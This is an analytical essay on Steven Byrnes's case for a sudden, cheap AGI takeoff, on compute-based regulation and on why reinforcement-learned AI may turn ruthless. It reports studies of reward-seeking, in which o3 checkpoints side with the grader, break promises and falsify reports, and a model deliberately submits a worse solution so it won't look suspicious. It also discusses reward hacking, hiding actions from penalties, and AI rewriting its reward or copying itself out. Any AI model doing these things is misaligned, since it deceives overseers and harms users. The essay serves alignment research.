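*Foom & Doom 1* says one consumer gaming graphics card would be roughly enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. Byrnes says he won't defend this estimate there. His earlier defense of it, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), is mostly about running an AGI rather than training one.

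Byrnes starts with the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. Each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which makes at most about 10¹⁴ signals a second. He counts one arithmetic operation per signal. An RTX 4090, the best gaming graphics card at the time, performs about as many operations a second (8.3 × 10¹³).

Byrnes thinks an AGI would need much less computing power, because a program can use the brain's methods without simulating its cells. He compares this to running old video games on a PC. A 3-gigahertz PC struggled to reproduce every detail of the 3-megahertz Super Nintendo console, but 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s had played the same games well enough. He lowers his estimate by a factor of about 100 for this reason, and acknowledges that he doesn't justify the number. He gives a 75% chance that one such PC could run an AGI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann.

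Other estimates are higher. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. The second figure is a million times the first, and even the first is ten times Byrnes's.

Memory may be a bigger problem than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit is about four times what an RTX 4090 can hold, but Byrnes kept his 75% estimate. Jacob Cannell, another researcher, thinks training would take about 1,000 cards, mainly because of memory. Some readers also objected that these cards reach top speed only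 on large, regular calculations, whereas brain activity is scattered and sparse.

The case for cheap training is shorter. Raising a baby to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. For language models, the AI researcher Holden Karnofsky put the same ratio at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference beyond saying that different algorithms are different. At his upper limit, 20 years of brain activity comes to

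10¹⁴ × 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²² operations.

His 2025 figure is lower, at 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4. One RTX 4090 would take nearly eight years to do that many. Byrnes expects researchers to use something more like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips. At full speed, those would take a little over three weeks, reasonably close to the "couple weeks" he predicts.

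The argument's weak point is that the 2023 estimate describes AGI three years after people widely know how to build it, when they have had time to make it efficient. A sudden takeoff on a few chips requires the *first* AGI to be that efficient. Byrnes expects researchers to do most of the efficiency work while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant, because nobody would sit through a year of training if a few months of programming could make it much shorter. But in 2023 he thought that if he was badly wrong, the most likely reason was that researchers would miss one of the brain's important principles and make up for it with brute force, in which case the first AGI would need a large data centre.

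### AlphaZero

Byrnes expects so little work after the first impressive results mainly because he thinks the new AI won't copy people. Copying makes a language model useful early, but how to improve it after that is much less clear. An AI that doesn't copy has to work out everything for itself, including language. Byrnes thinks anything that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing useful intellectual work, so researchers would have to solve most of the hard problems before the AI produced impressive results.

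Byrnes's model for this is AlphaZero, which starts with the rules of a game and a neural network that plays at random. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these guesses to look ahead and find better moves. The program plays a game against itself this way, then adjusts the network to match the moves the search found and the result of the game. It does this millions of times. Human play has no role in the process, so nothing in it changes when the program reaches human level. Byrnes says it takes a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person and very little more to get it far beyond.

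Byrnes thinks the first AGI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in a single training run. AlphaGo Zero improved similarly at Go. After 15 hours of one training run, its rating was about 2,400, roughly that of the 1,000th-best human player. After 40 hours, it was about 4,000, somewhat higher than any human's. Nobody had to invent anything during those 25 hours for it to improve.

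Go is unusually convenient to learn, though. The rules determine who won, and a program can lose a million games with almost no consequences. An AI learning to run a company would get slower and less clear feedback. People can learn from such feedback, but they also learn a lot from one another. One reader suggested that relying on learning from people might slow an AI down around human level too, even if it learned by understanding people instead of copying them.

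Byrnes says the new paradigm will struggle to get attention or money until it does things that language models can't. That was already difficult in 2025, and since then a language model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. As language models improve, a new AI will have to be closer to superintelligence before it can surpass them. This makes his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years more plausible, but partly because he starts counting at that later point. He may also be wrong about attention and money, since investors are already backing several alternatives that can't yet compete with language models.

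### The case for a gradual takeoff

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says he thinks people will have a worse version of any new paradigm before they have a good one, and that the worse version will first become useful with an enormous amount of computing power. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

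An AI might match top human experts while using 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Reaching the brain's efficiency would then take much more research, and in the meantime the supply of chips would limit what the AI could do. This is the bottleneck Byrnes asked for, but he expects neuroscience to make the research quick, because once people understand roughly how the brain figures things out, they can look up the details in 100,000 existing papers. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely.

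Greenblatt also expects developers to mix the new method with imitation. The brain imitates much less than a language model does, but he thinks a brain-like AI would do better if it were also trained with 10²⁶ operations to imitate the best human data. It would then become useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, and people would have advance warning.

Byrnes doubts that this would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, so she asks what he means. If part of her brain made her repeat it whenever the same situation came up, she would probably learn less. Greenblatt replied that language models don't simply repeat things either, because what they learn from random code makes them better at all kinds of other tasks. He said the question is whether developers can find any good use for human data, and they have a strong incentive to try. He seems right, because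 Byrnes's example shows only that one crude way of adding imitation would be harmful, and developers could try many others.

Another reader argued that because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found a few of them might have a slow or expensive AGI and years of work ahead. Someone replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but a person who copies a finished engine piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in. Byrnes thinks an AI missing any essential part wouldn't do anything impressive enough to start his count.

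Greenblatt measures progress at Go in standard deviations, a unit of how far someone is from average. A player two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of players. He puts "strongly superhuman" at 7.5, which is 3 above the best person alive. Judging from AlphaGo Zero, ten times more computing brings 2 to 4 standard deviations, so he estimates that going from 2 to 7.5 takes 30 to 300 times more. He warns that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, and that the final version of AlphaGo Zero used a bigger network and trained for much longer. Go programs in general, many of which used human games or human rules of thumb, took years to get from the bottom to the top of the human range.

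Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates a smaller gain for AI in general, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with huge uncertainty. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4, with the equivalent of 10 to 30 times more computing than GPT-3.5, did about one standard deviation better on school and university exams. At the estimated rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more effective compute.

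How hard it would be to supply 300 times as much computing depends on how much the first AGI takes to train. If an AGI as capable as a skilled human takes 2 × 10²² operations, 300 times as much is 6 × 10²⁴, less than a third of what GPT-4 took, and a large company could supply it within days. If it takes as much computation as 1,000 human lifetimes, or about 3 × 10²⁶ operations by Greenblatt's estimate of a lifetime, 300 times as much is about 10²⁹, and companies would have to build data centres for years or find much better algorithms. Researchers therefore disagree about speed largely because they disagree about how much computing the first AGI will need.

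In another comment, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than the equivalent of 32 H100s would go from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. But he expects takeoff to last only six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, which overlaps with Byrnes's range. Redwood Research's median guess still implies fast progress, with better software alone matching the effect of a millionfold increase in computing power in the first year after AIs fully automate AI research. The big practical difference is that in Greenblatt's picture powerful AI is already doing visible work before the last jump, while in Byrnes's picture almost nobody has heard of it.

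### What language models needed

Byrnes asked Greenblatt what people had done since 2019 to make language models more efficient. Greenblatt said that much of it was secret and that somebody should write a review. In February 2026 Byrnes wrote one, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, although he has no experience training language models.

He wanted to settle an older argument about machine learning. Some people think researchers who try something new soon get close to the best results that their data and chips allow. Others think there are always many improvements left to find, which take thousands of person-years and together make the method many times more efficient. A sudden takeoff is much more plausible if the first group is right, because the new paradigm would be working nearly as well as it could soon after it first worked.

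The usual figures support the second group. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that pretraining gains not explained by more computing power have been equivalent to doubling that power every 5 to 14 months. It estimates a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of those years. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimated from other research that the ones they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10.

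Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes that matter more as models get bigger, above all the switch to the transformer. Byrnes gives a hypothetical example. Suppose the transformer is *N* times as efficient as the older design at 2018 scale and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025 scale. Epoch AI would then measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and a correction to how companies balanced model size against data, learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

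Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from multiplying a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for engineering. He expects the new paradigm not to depend on training data, so the factor for better data wouldn't apply. He also expects it to need so little computing power that researchers could test ideas much faster.

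This is useful evidence that a good method can come close to its limits quickly. But Byrnes leaves out advances such as RLVR because he can't express them as efficiency gains. One reader objected that they clearly are efficiency gains, since a small model with RLVR can match a much larger one without it. Whether or not such advances count as efficiency gains, language models needed years of work after the transformer to become as capable as they are. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen faster since early 2026, which could be another problem for Byrnes if the change comes mainly from better algorithms, but outsiders can't tell how much of it does. Byrnes himself says the comparison isn't terribly strong evidence either way.

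### Thresholds in the law

Governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's makers must then assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53 applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

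| | Operations | Compared with Byrnes's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's next-paradigm AGI | 2 × 10²² | 1 |
| A human lifetime (Greenblatt's estimate) | 3 × 10²³ | 15 times |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | 500 times |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 times |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 5,000 times |

An AGI like the one Byrnes expects would be far below both thresholds, even if his estimate were off by a factor of 100. Training such an AGI would cost about $13,000 at the 2025 price of $200,000 for a human lifetime's worth of computing.

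The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on factors such as test results and numbers of users. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which is exactly when Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive. SB 53 requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, and a new company with a new paradigm probably wouldn't earn that much.

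Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem. A limit of 10²² operations would cover many harmless models, and inspectors would have to find everyone with ten good chips. Byrnes thinks restricting the research is hopeless, because it consists of people experimenting with toy models and publishing the results. He points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm. The algorithm spread anyway, and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional. Tests would also be less informative, because an AI that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out a month later.

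Byrnes still sees slight value in governments knowing where the large data centres are. The value may be greater than that, because an AI trained on ten chips would be much more dangerous with a million copies, and it would need other people's chips to run them. Byrnes himself lists unsecured chips among the things a new superintelligence could use to gain power. Protecting large data centres against theft and hacking could therefore help even if training takes few chips, though perhaps not for long against a superintelligence.

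### Campaigns against language models

Byrnes wants AGI to come later, but he doubts that present campaigns will delay it much, because they focus on language models and the companies that build them, and he thinks the research that leads to AGI is happening elsewhere. He compares that research to work on a spacecraft's heat tiles, which does nothing for aeroplanes. In his view, someone who judges every advance in AI by whether it improves language models will overlook the advances that lead to AGI.

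Byrnes also thinks the campaigns may help the people trying to replace language models, because they can tell campaigners that they dislike language models too. He says almost everyone he can think of who does this work presents it as good for safety, using words such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He believes most of them are sincere. LeCun makes a similar case, calling language models a dead end and saying his alternative would be safer.

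Byrnes gives examples of researchers describing their work this way, but his examples don't show that any campaign has brought these researchers money or protected them from regulation. A campaign that slowed the language-model companies might also slow the search for a successor, because those companies pay for chips, train engineers, and are building models that could help with the search. Or it could push talented people and cheap computers towards other paradigms. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

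Campaigners could avoid some of the risk by asking for limits on AGI or superintelligence of any kind. Unlike a rule against training large language models, a rule based on what a system can do would also cover the next paradigm, although it is much harder to enforce. Byrnes favours public education about AI risk that isn't tied to language models. He expects it to delay AGI only slightly and supports it mostly for other reasons, such as getting more people to work on safety.

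### If the first versions are expensive

Rules based on training compute look much better if Greenblatt is right. Training an AI with as much computing as 1,000 human brains do in a lifetime would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is three times California's threshold and thirty times the EU's. Only a few companies could train it, and governments would know which ones.

Go programs are a small precedent for better performance with less computing power. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 ran on 48 of Google's AI chips. The next year, AlphaGo Zero ran on four and beat that version by 100 games to none.

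Byrnes argued in 2023 that a university group or a start-up might well find the new method, because people do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. The group might then develop it to human level on the machines it had, instead of spending months adapting it to a giant data centre. This is plausible if the method needs as little computing power as he thinks. Otherwise, the group will run out of computing power and have to go to someone who has more.

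Even if the first AGI needed a lot of computing, governments would have only a limited time before later versions needed much less. Suppose the first takes 10²⁶ operations, and researchers then reduce that to 2 × 10²², a factor of 5,000. The older estimates for language models imply that the computing needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A critic replied that this result came mostly from a few models, such as Grok 3, that had used unusually large amounts of computing for their ability.

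| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time to fall 5,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.8 years |
| 16 times | 3.1 years |
| 60 times | 2.1 years |
| 1 million times (Redwood Research's guess, after AIs automate the research) | 7 months |

These rates come from language models or guesswork, and a new paradigm might have different ones. Still, they suggest that a compute threshold could work for several years if people do the research, but for less than a year if AIs do it. A government that wanted more time would have to use the threshold to stop the first compute-intensive system from working on successors that need less compute.

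Limiting computing power may also slow progress in algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that many past improvements to language models help more at larger scales, and treats this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithms would fail without limits on computing. A cap on computing would therefore make some of these improvements less valuable. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a method that already works on ten chips.

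Even someone who finds Byrnes persuasive has reason to support compute rules. He gave a one in four chance that a single gaming PC would not be enough even to run an AGI, and the first AGI could need far more computing power than a mature one. If the new AI needs more computing power than he expects, the rules may provide the only warning of it. If he is right, they will miss it but do little harm, as long as nobody mistakes them for a complete defence.

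## Why a new kind of AI might be harder to align

A cheap AI that arrived suddenly would be more worrying if people couldn't trust it, and Byrnes thinks they couldn't. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he explains why he expects a superintelligence to be ruthless unless somebody invents new techniques. He doesn't think this of today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), he accepts that Claude's apparent niceness is some reason to feel good about current models, but he thinks the next kind of AI will get its motives from a different source.

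### Two ways to do something impressive

Byrnes points out that an AI can't found a company or invent a science by acting at random. If its actions add up to a skilful plan, something must explain why it picked them over an enormous number of useless ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

One way an AI can choose actions is by imitation, doing something because a skilled person would have done it in similar circumstances. Byrnes says people copy others only if they want to, so you might take up skateboarding because someone you admire does it, but probably not because someone you despise does. A freshly pretrained network copies people without wanting anything, and it picks up their restraint along with their skills. Most people who write kindly to a stranger aren't plotting against that stranger, so a network that imitates such people usually isn't plotting either.

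The other explanation is consequentialism, where the AI searches for actions that achieve its goals. RL agents and planning programs are built to do this, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to combine the two. Such an AI would also watch people, but only to learn how the world works. In his example, a man named Ahmed waits in a queue, gets an ice cream, and bothers nobody. An observer without social instincts learns that queueing is one way to get ice cream, but doesn't come to feel that people ought to queue, however well it understands Ahmed's feelings. Hunters and soldiers can likewise work out what their targets are thinking without coming to share their goals.

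An AI that learns by imitating people can also plan. For example, a network that imitates a good chess player has to do something like planning, because the player does. Byrnes cares about whether the AI's behaviour comes from imitating people or from searching for actions that get results.

### "It's good if the human is happy"

Suppose programmers give a consequentialist AI the objective that it's good if the human is happy. Byrnes says the AI will turn this into "ruthlessly maximize the probability that the human is happy", which could mean forcibly drugging the human.

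Some invented numbers show how this happens. The AI counts a woman as happy if she smiles and says she feels good a month from now, and it compares three plans:

| Plan | Chance that she counts as happy |
|---|---|
| Help her find a better job | 60% |
| Introduce her to people she would like | 75% |
| Keep her on a euphoric drug by force | 99% |

An AI that compares only these chances will choose the drug, even if it doesn't dislike her and its search works perfectly. Smiling and feeling good are reasonable signs of a good life among the plans people would normally consider, but a powerful search also finds plans nobody would consider.

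If happiness is worth 1 point, the programmers might add a rule that deducts 10 points when they catch the AI drugging someone. The drug is worth 0.24 points more than the best alternative, so the AI will still use it whenever the chance of getting caught is below 2.4%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but also gives the AI more reason to hide what it does. Byrnes similarly says that "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

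An imitator would respond to the same request very differently. If one person in 10,000 would drug a friend to cheer her up, a perfect imitator would do it about one time in 10,000. That is still too often for a system with a billion users, but better imitation wouldn't make it more common.

Byrnes is happy for ruthless consequentialist AIs to play chess or design chips. His evidence that the kind of AI he expects would be ruthless by default comes from RL programs of the 2010s and earlier, one of which paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. People collected such examples because they were funny, so the examples don't show how often this happens. The programs also had no model of what their makers wanted, whereas a superintelligence would know exactly. But the AI in the drug example could know that the woman doesn't want the drug and still give it to her, because its objective doesn't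 include what she wants.

Even a good objective might not be enough. An RL agent plans using a learned estimate of what will be rewarded, and this estimate can be wrong about plans it has never tried. Normally the real reward corrects the estimate afterwards, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward or send a copy of the agent elsewhere.

### Two routes to the same danger

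Byrnes then argues that superintelligence will be ruthless whether or not it comes from language models. He expects language models to keep getting their abilities mainly by imitation, as he thinks they do now. In that case, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and another kind of AI, driven by consequentialism, will become superintelligent instead. If someone changes language models so that they no longer rely mainly on imitation, they may become superintelligent themselves, but only because consequentialism would then drive them.

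This makes his fear depend less on his doubts about language models. Someone who decides, after the mathematics of 2026, that language models will reach superintelligence has only moved from the first case to the second.

The second case needs more support, because a modified language model would start out with human habits. Byrnes gives some in the discussion under the essay, where he returns to his box of language models that must invent new sciences without help. If the models keep whichever new ideas seem right to them, he expects errors to build up until the whole system goes badly wrong. So what they keep has to depend on results, which amounts to giving them an objective. As the models go on retraining themselves, human text also becomes a smaller share of what they have learned from. If a model learned from 10 trillion tokens of human text and then from another 10 trillion of its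 own every century, the human share would be 9% after a thousand years.

A smaller share of the data needn't mean a smaller influence on motives, though. People learn for fifty years after they grow up and mostly keep their character. One reader pointed out that people often notice when success at a smaller goal is leading them away from what they really value, and then change course. Byrnes could answer that people's social instincts keep working all their lives, whereas pretraining happens once. That is a good reason to worry about the second case, but the first is still worse, because there the AI never had human habits to lose.

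Others who study the second case also treat it as a separate problem. *My research agenda and work* argues that the most likely route to an AI capable of taking over is a language model with added systems for continuous learning and managing its own work. It predicts that these additions will make alignment harder, but describes a search for alignment plans that use the strengths of language models. It also says that Byrnes's kind of AI could overtake language models.

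### Are there only two options?

One reader asked Byrnes where he had shown that imitation and consequentialism were the only ways to do impressive things. He replied that ordinary programming can do them too, though he doesn't think it leads to superintelligence. He said that if there were another promising approach, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This argument is hard to reconcile with his belief that the most important algorithm in AI is still undiscovered.

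AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a limited third option. It learned from measurements of proteins rather than by imitating people, and it doesn't pursue goals in the world. Byrnes would say that prediction gives an AI facts but not a way to decide what to do next in an unfamiliar field. He is probably right that a pure predictor couldn't run a company, but people could use many such predictors to get much of the science they want from AI.

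Mixtures are a bigger problem for the argument. Byrnes himself thinks a superintelligence could be an "impure" consequentialist, meaning that it cares how it acts as well as what results. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend can put all her intelligence into it without looking for loopholes. He considers three reasons why an AI might end up caring only about results:

- AIs with scruples might lose out to AIs without them. Byrnes replies that an AI equal to a million sped-up copies of von Neumann could stop rivals from ever appearing, even if it had some scruples.
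- An AI that thinks about its own preferences might drop the ones that aren't about results. He hasn't seen a convincing version of this argument.
- Training might favour whatever earns the most reward, and an AI that cares only about reward would earn the most. He finds this one "real and scary" for brain-like AGI, because the usual reward functions judge only what an AI can be seen to do.

Byrnes thinks all three point in the right direction, though none is conclusive. So even on his account, consequentialism doesn't have to be ruthless. He claims it will be ruthless by default, because nobody knows how to write a reward that would prevent this. Most of his case depends on this claim, which is easier to defend than the claim that there are only two options.

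### Why people aren't ruthless

People are a counterexample to the idea that a capable mind with goals must be ruthless. They pursue goals and invented everything in the modern economy, yet they mostly don't murder one another for gain. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave them. Most people who see someone looking sad feel a little sorry for that person without deciding to. Byrnes thinks this makes it hard for them to imagine a mind that doesn't work that way. He says that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others ended up teaching them to fake it better. He also rejects the idea that an AI will become decent because decency usually serves its goals. If decency serves them in 95% of situations, a ruthless AI will be decent in those and do something else in the other 5%.

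A harder objection is that evolution produced love and curiosity even though it favoured people who left many descendants, which sounds like a reward for ruthlessness. Byrnes has argued that someone who cared only about having grandchildren would have at least as many as anyone else, because they could copy any strategy that worked, including kindness. He says evolution didn't produce such people because it had no way to build a desire for grandchildren into the brain, and because people aren't good enough at long-term planning for that desire to help them have more. He doesn't think either reason would protect us from an AI trained on rewards.

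The second reason might protect us a little. An AI in training would presumably also go through a stage of being bad at long-term planning, and it might form milder motives then. It is unclear whether those motives would last, because Byrnes expects the reward to keep shaping the AI for as long as it runs.

Byrnes thinks the developers of a brain-like AI could easily copy the brain's ability to learn without copying the drives that make people kind, because the learning algorithm is mainly in the cortex, whereas the basic drives come mostly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He imagines a program with an empty space labelled "reward function", and claims that nobody knows what to put there to keep the AI from trying to kill everyone.

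Byrnes does think there is an answer. He guesses that the genome builds compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are. This makes him less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He also expects programmers to write an AI's drives directly, whereas evolution could only shape people's drives and leave those drives to shape their behaviour over a lifetime.

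Another idea is to train a judge model on examples of good and bad behaviour and use its ratings as the reward, as companies do when they train language models on human preferences. Byrnes thinks this works for language models because they already behave sensibly and need only a little of this training. With too much, the model finds nonsense that the judge rates highly, such as printing "bean" over and over. A brain-like AI would get all its behaviour from the reward, so it would need much more of this training, and a capable AI would find ways to earn high ratings that are far more harmful than printing nonsense.

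Checking such an AI would be difficult too, because it would keep learning. Byrnes imagines one that has spent six months planning a new company. A weaker, trusted AI can't judge a single decision without learning most of what went into it, so checking 0.1% of the decisions takes nearly as much work as checking all of them. The weaker AI's motives might also change as it learned. These problems would be smaller if an AI learned slowly, or if its makers could read its reasoning.

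### Whether human habits survive reinforcement learning

The best objection to the second case is that a language model might keep human-like aims however much RL its makers add. Current models give some reason for hope. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), called most of them pretty well aligned. He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or a median human, but he was still very worried about later models. Shapira was surprised that a new version of Claude Code was so capable and still friendly, so he interviewed Byrnes again in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*. They discussed RLVR as a "thin layer" of consequentialism over the rest of the model.

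A standard formula shows why the thickness of that layer matters. Companies often penalise a model during RL for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If β is the weight of this penalty, the best the model can do is to choose each action with

probability after RL ∝ probability before RL × *e*^(reward/β).

Suppose the imitator from the earlier example drugs people one time in 10,000 and otherwise introduces them to new friends. Drugging earns a reward of 0.99, and introductions earn 0.75. With β = 0.1, RL multiplies the odds of drugging by 11, so the model still does it only about 0.1% of the time. With β = 0.02, RL multiplies the odds by more than 160,000, and the model drugs people 94% of the time. The same bad reward leaves the model's human habits mostly intact under weak optimization but overrides them when optimization is stronger.

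Byrnes outlines the same worry without numbers. He divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: behaviour that stays nice, behaviour that is nice until there is a chance to betray someone, and everything else. Training on human preferences mostly removes the third kind, and he expects it to leave the ratio between the first two unchanged. RLVR selects for success by any means, so he expects the second kind to become more common relative to the first. He isn't sure whether better training could prevent this entirely.

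*Success without dignity* is more hopeful, suggesting that pretraining could give an AI the ordinary human idea of doing what a supervisor hopes for, which RL could then strengthen. The AI could also learn the idea of fooling the supervisor from pretraining, but deception might be too hard to get away with if people make even basic checks, especially if the AI is no smarter than they are. This argument is much less reassuring about a superintelligence.

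One of Byrnes's readers thought it more than 50% likely that training a model's character, both early on and during later learning, would keep it nice. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment: if everyone who had ever written "I'm going to be honest" had then lied, training a model to call itself honest would produce a liar. He concluded that character training works only while a model uses words as people do, and he expects models to stop doing so as they drift away from human text. The thought experiment doesn't show how fast a model would drift, and companies could slow the drift by continuing to mix human text into the training.

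A model's tendencies before heavy RL probably matter as well. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which RL mostly strengthens whatever an AI already tends to do. If real training works like this, an AI's initial character could persist through RL, whether it is good or bad.

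### Do language models side with the grader?

A model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is a high score behave the same way as long as the grader rewards helping users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

The researchers had a language model write thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy uses the marks that the grader prefers in its set, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the leadership's. Stating the preferences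 in the prompt would have been easier, but a model might have disbelieved them or guessed that it was being tested.

They first tried this method on models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. In most comparisons, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four kinds of task.

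They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions more often followed the grader when it conflicted with the users, the leadership or an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main kinds of task and mixed on the other two.

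Another experiment pitted honesty against finishing a job. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its task. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The 9% is as interesting as the 87%, because the late version was the more honest of the two when it thought honesty would be rewarded. That would be fairly reassuring if graders were always present and never wrong, but Byrnes worries about what happens when they are absent or mistaken.

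Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b normally shifted its coding style by 33 percentage points towards whatever it inferred the grader preferred. After RL taught it to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

The o3 versions are old, and safety training might have changed them. But Højmark and colleagues also list signs of the same thing in newer models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of its internal activity found signs that the model was aware of the grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where it never mentioned one. A Claude Mythos model that had obtained the correct answers submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

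*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect didn't appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo may have had too little RL for the effect to show. Still, it is the only one of these tests that outsiders can check from start to finish, and it suggests that RLVR doesn't always make a model side with its grader.

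### Why varied training might make it worse

RL makes a trait more common if attempts that show the trait tend to earn more reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to describe this. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait and *ω* is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 50% of the others. If a training step makes each kind more common in proportion to its success, the 10% becomes 11.8%, and after 12 such steps it is about half. If both kinds succeed equally often, nothing changes. Nothing changes either if the model never thinks about the grader at all, because RL can't strengthen what isn't there.

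The trait can spread simply because it tends to come with successful answers, even if it doesn't cause the success. In the paper's simulations, the reward rose identically in each setting while the traits changed differently, so developers who watch only the reward could miss these changes completely.

On 3 December, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on real models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

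Training in more varied environments can favor reward-seeking over tricks that work in only one environment. If a model makes 100,000 attempts in one environment, a trick that works only there has 100,000 chances to be reinforced. If those attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick has only 100 chances, while working out what the grader rewards still has 100,000. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant, given enough variety. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency can be offset by multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

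A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same goes for careful reasoning, and perhaps for sincerely trying to do what people ask. Varied training favours all of these over tricks that work in only a few environments. Which of them it favours most depends on how often each earns reward that the others miss, so reward-seeking would have little advantage if the grader made few mistakes. This matters because companies want varied training anyway, to make models more capable and to get rid of narrow bad habits.

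### From language models to another paradigm

These results support Byrnes's view of the second case. RL can make a language model prioritize its grader over the people it works for, even though the model began by imitating people. The results don't show that the model will become ruthless in general. Breaking a promise in order to pass a test is wrong, but it is far less extreme than trying to get rid of everyone who might lower the model's score.

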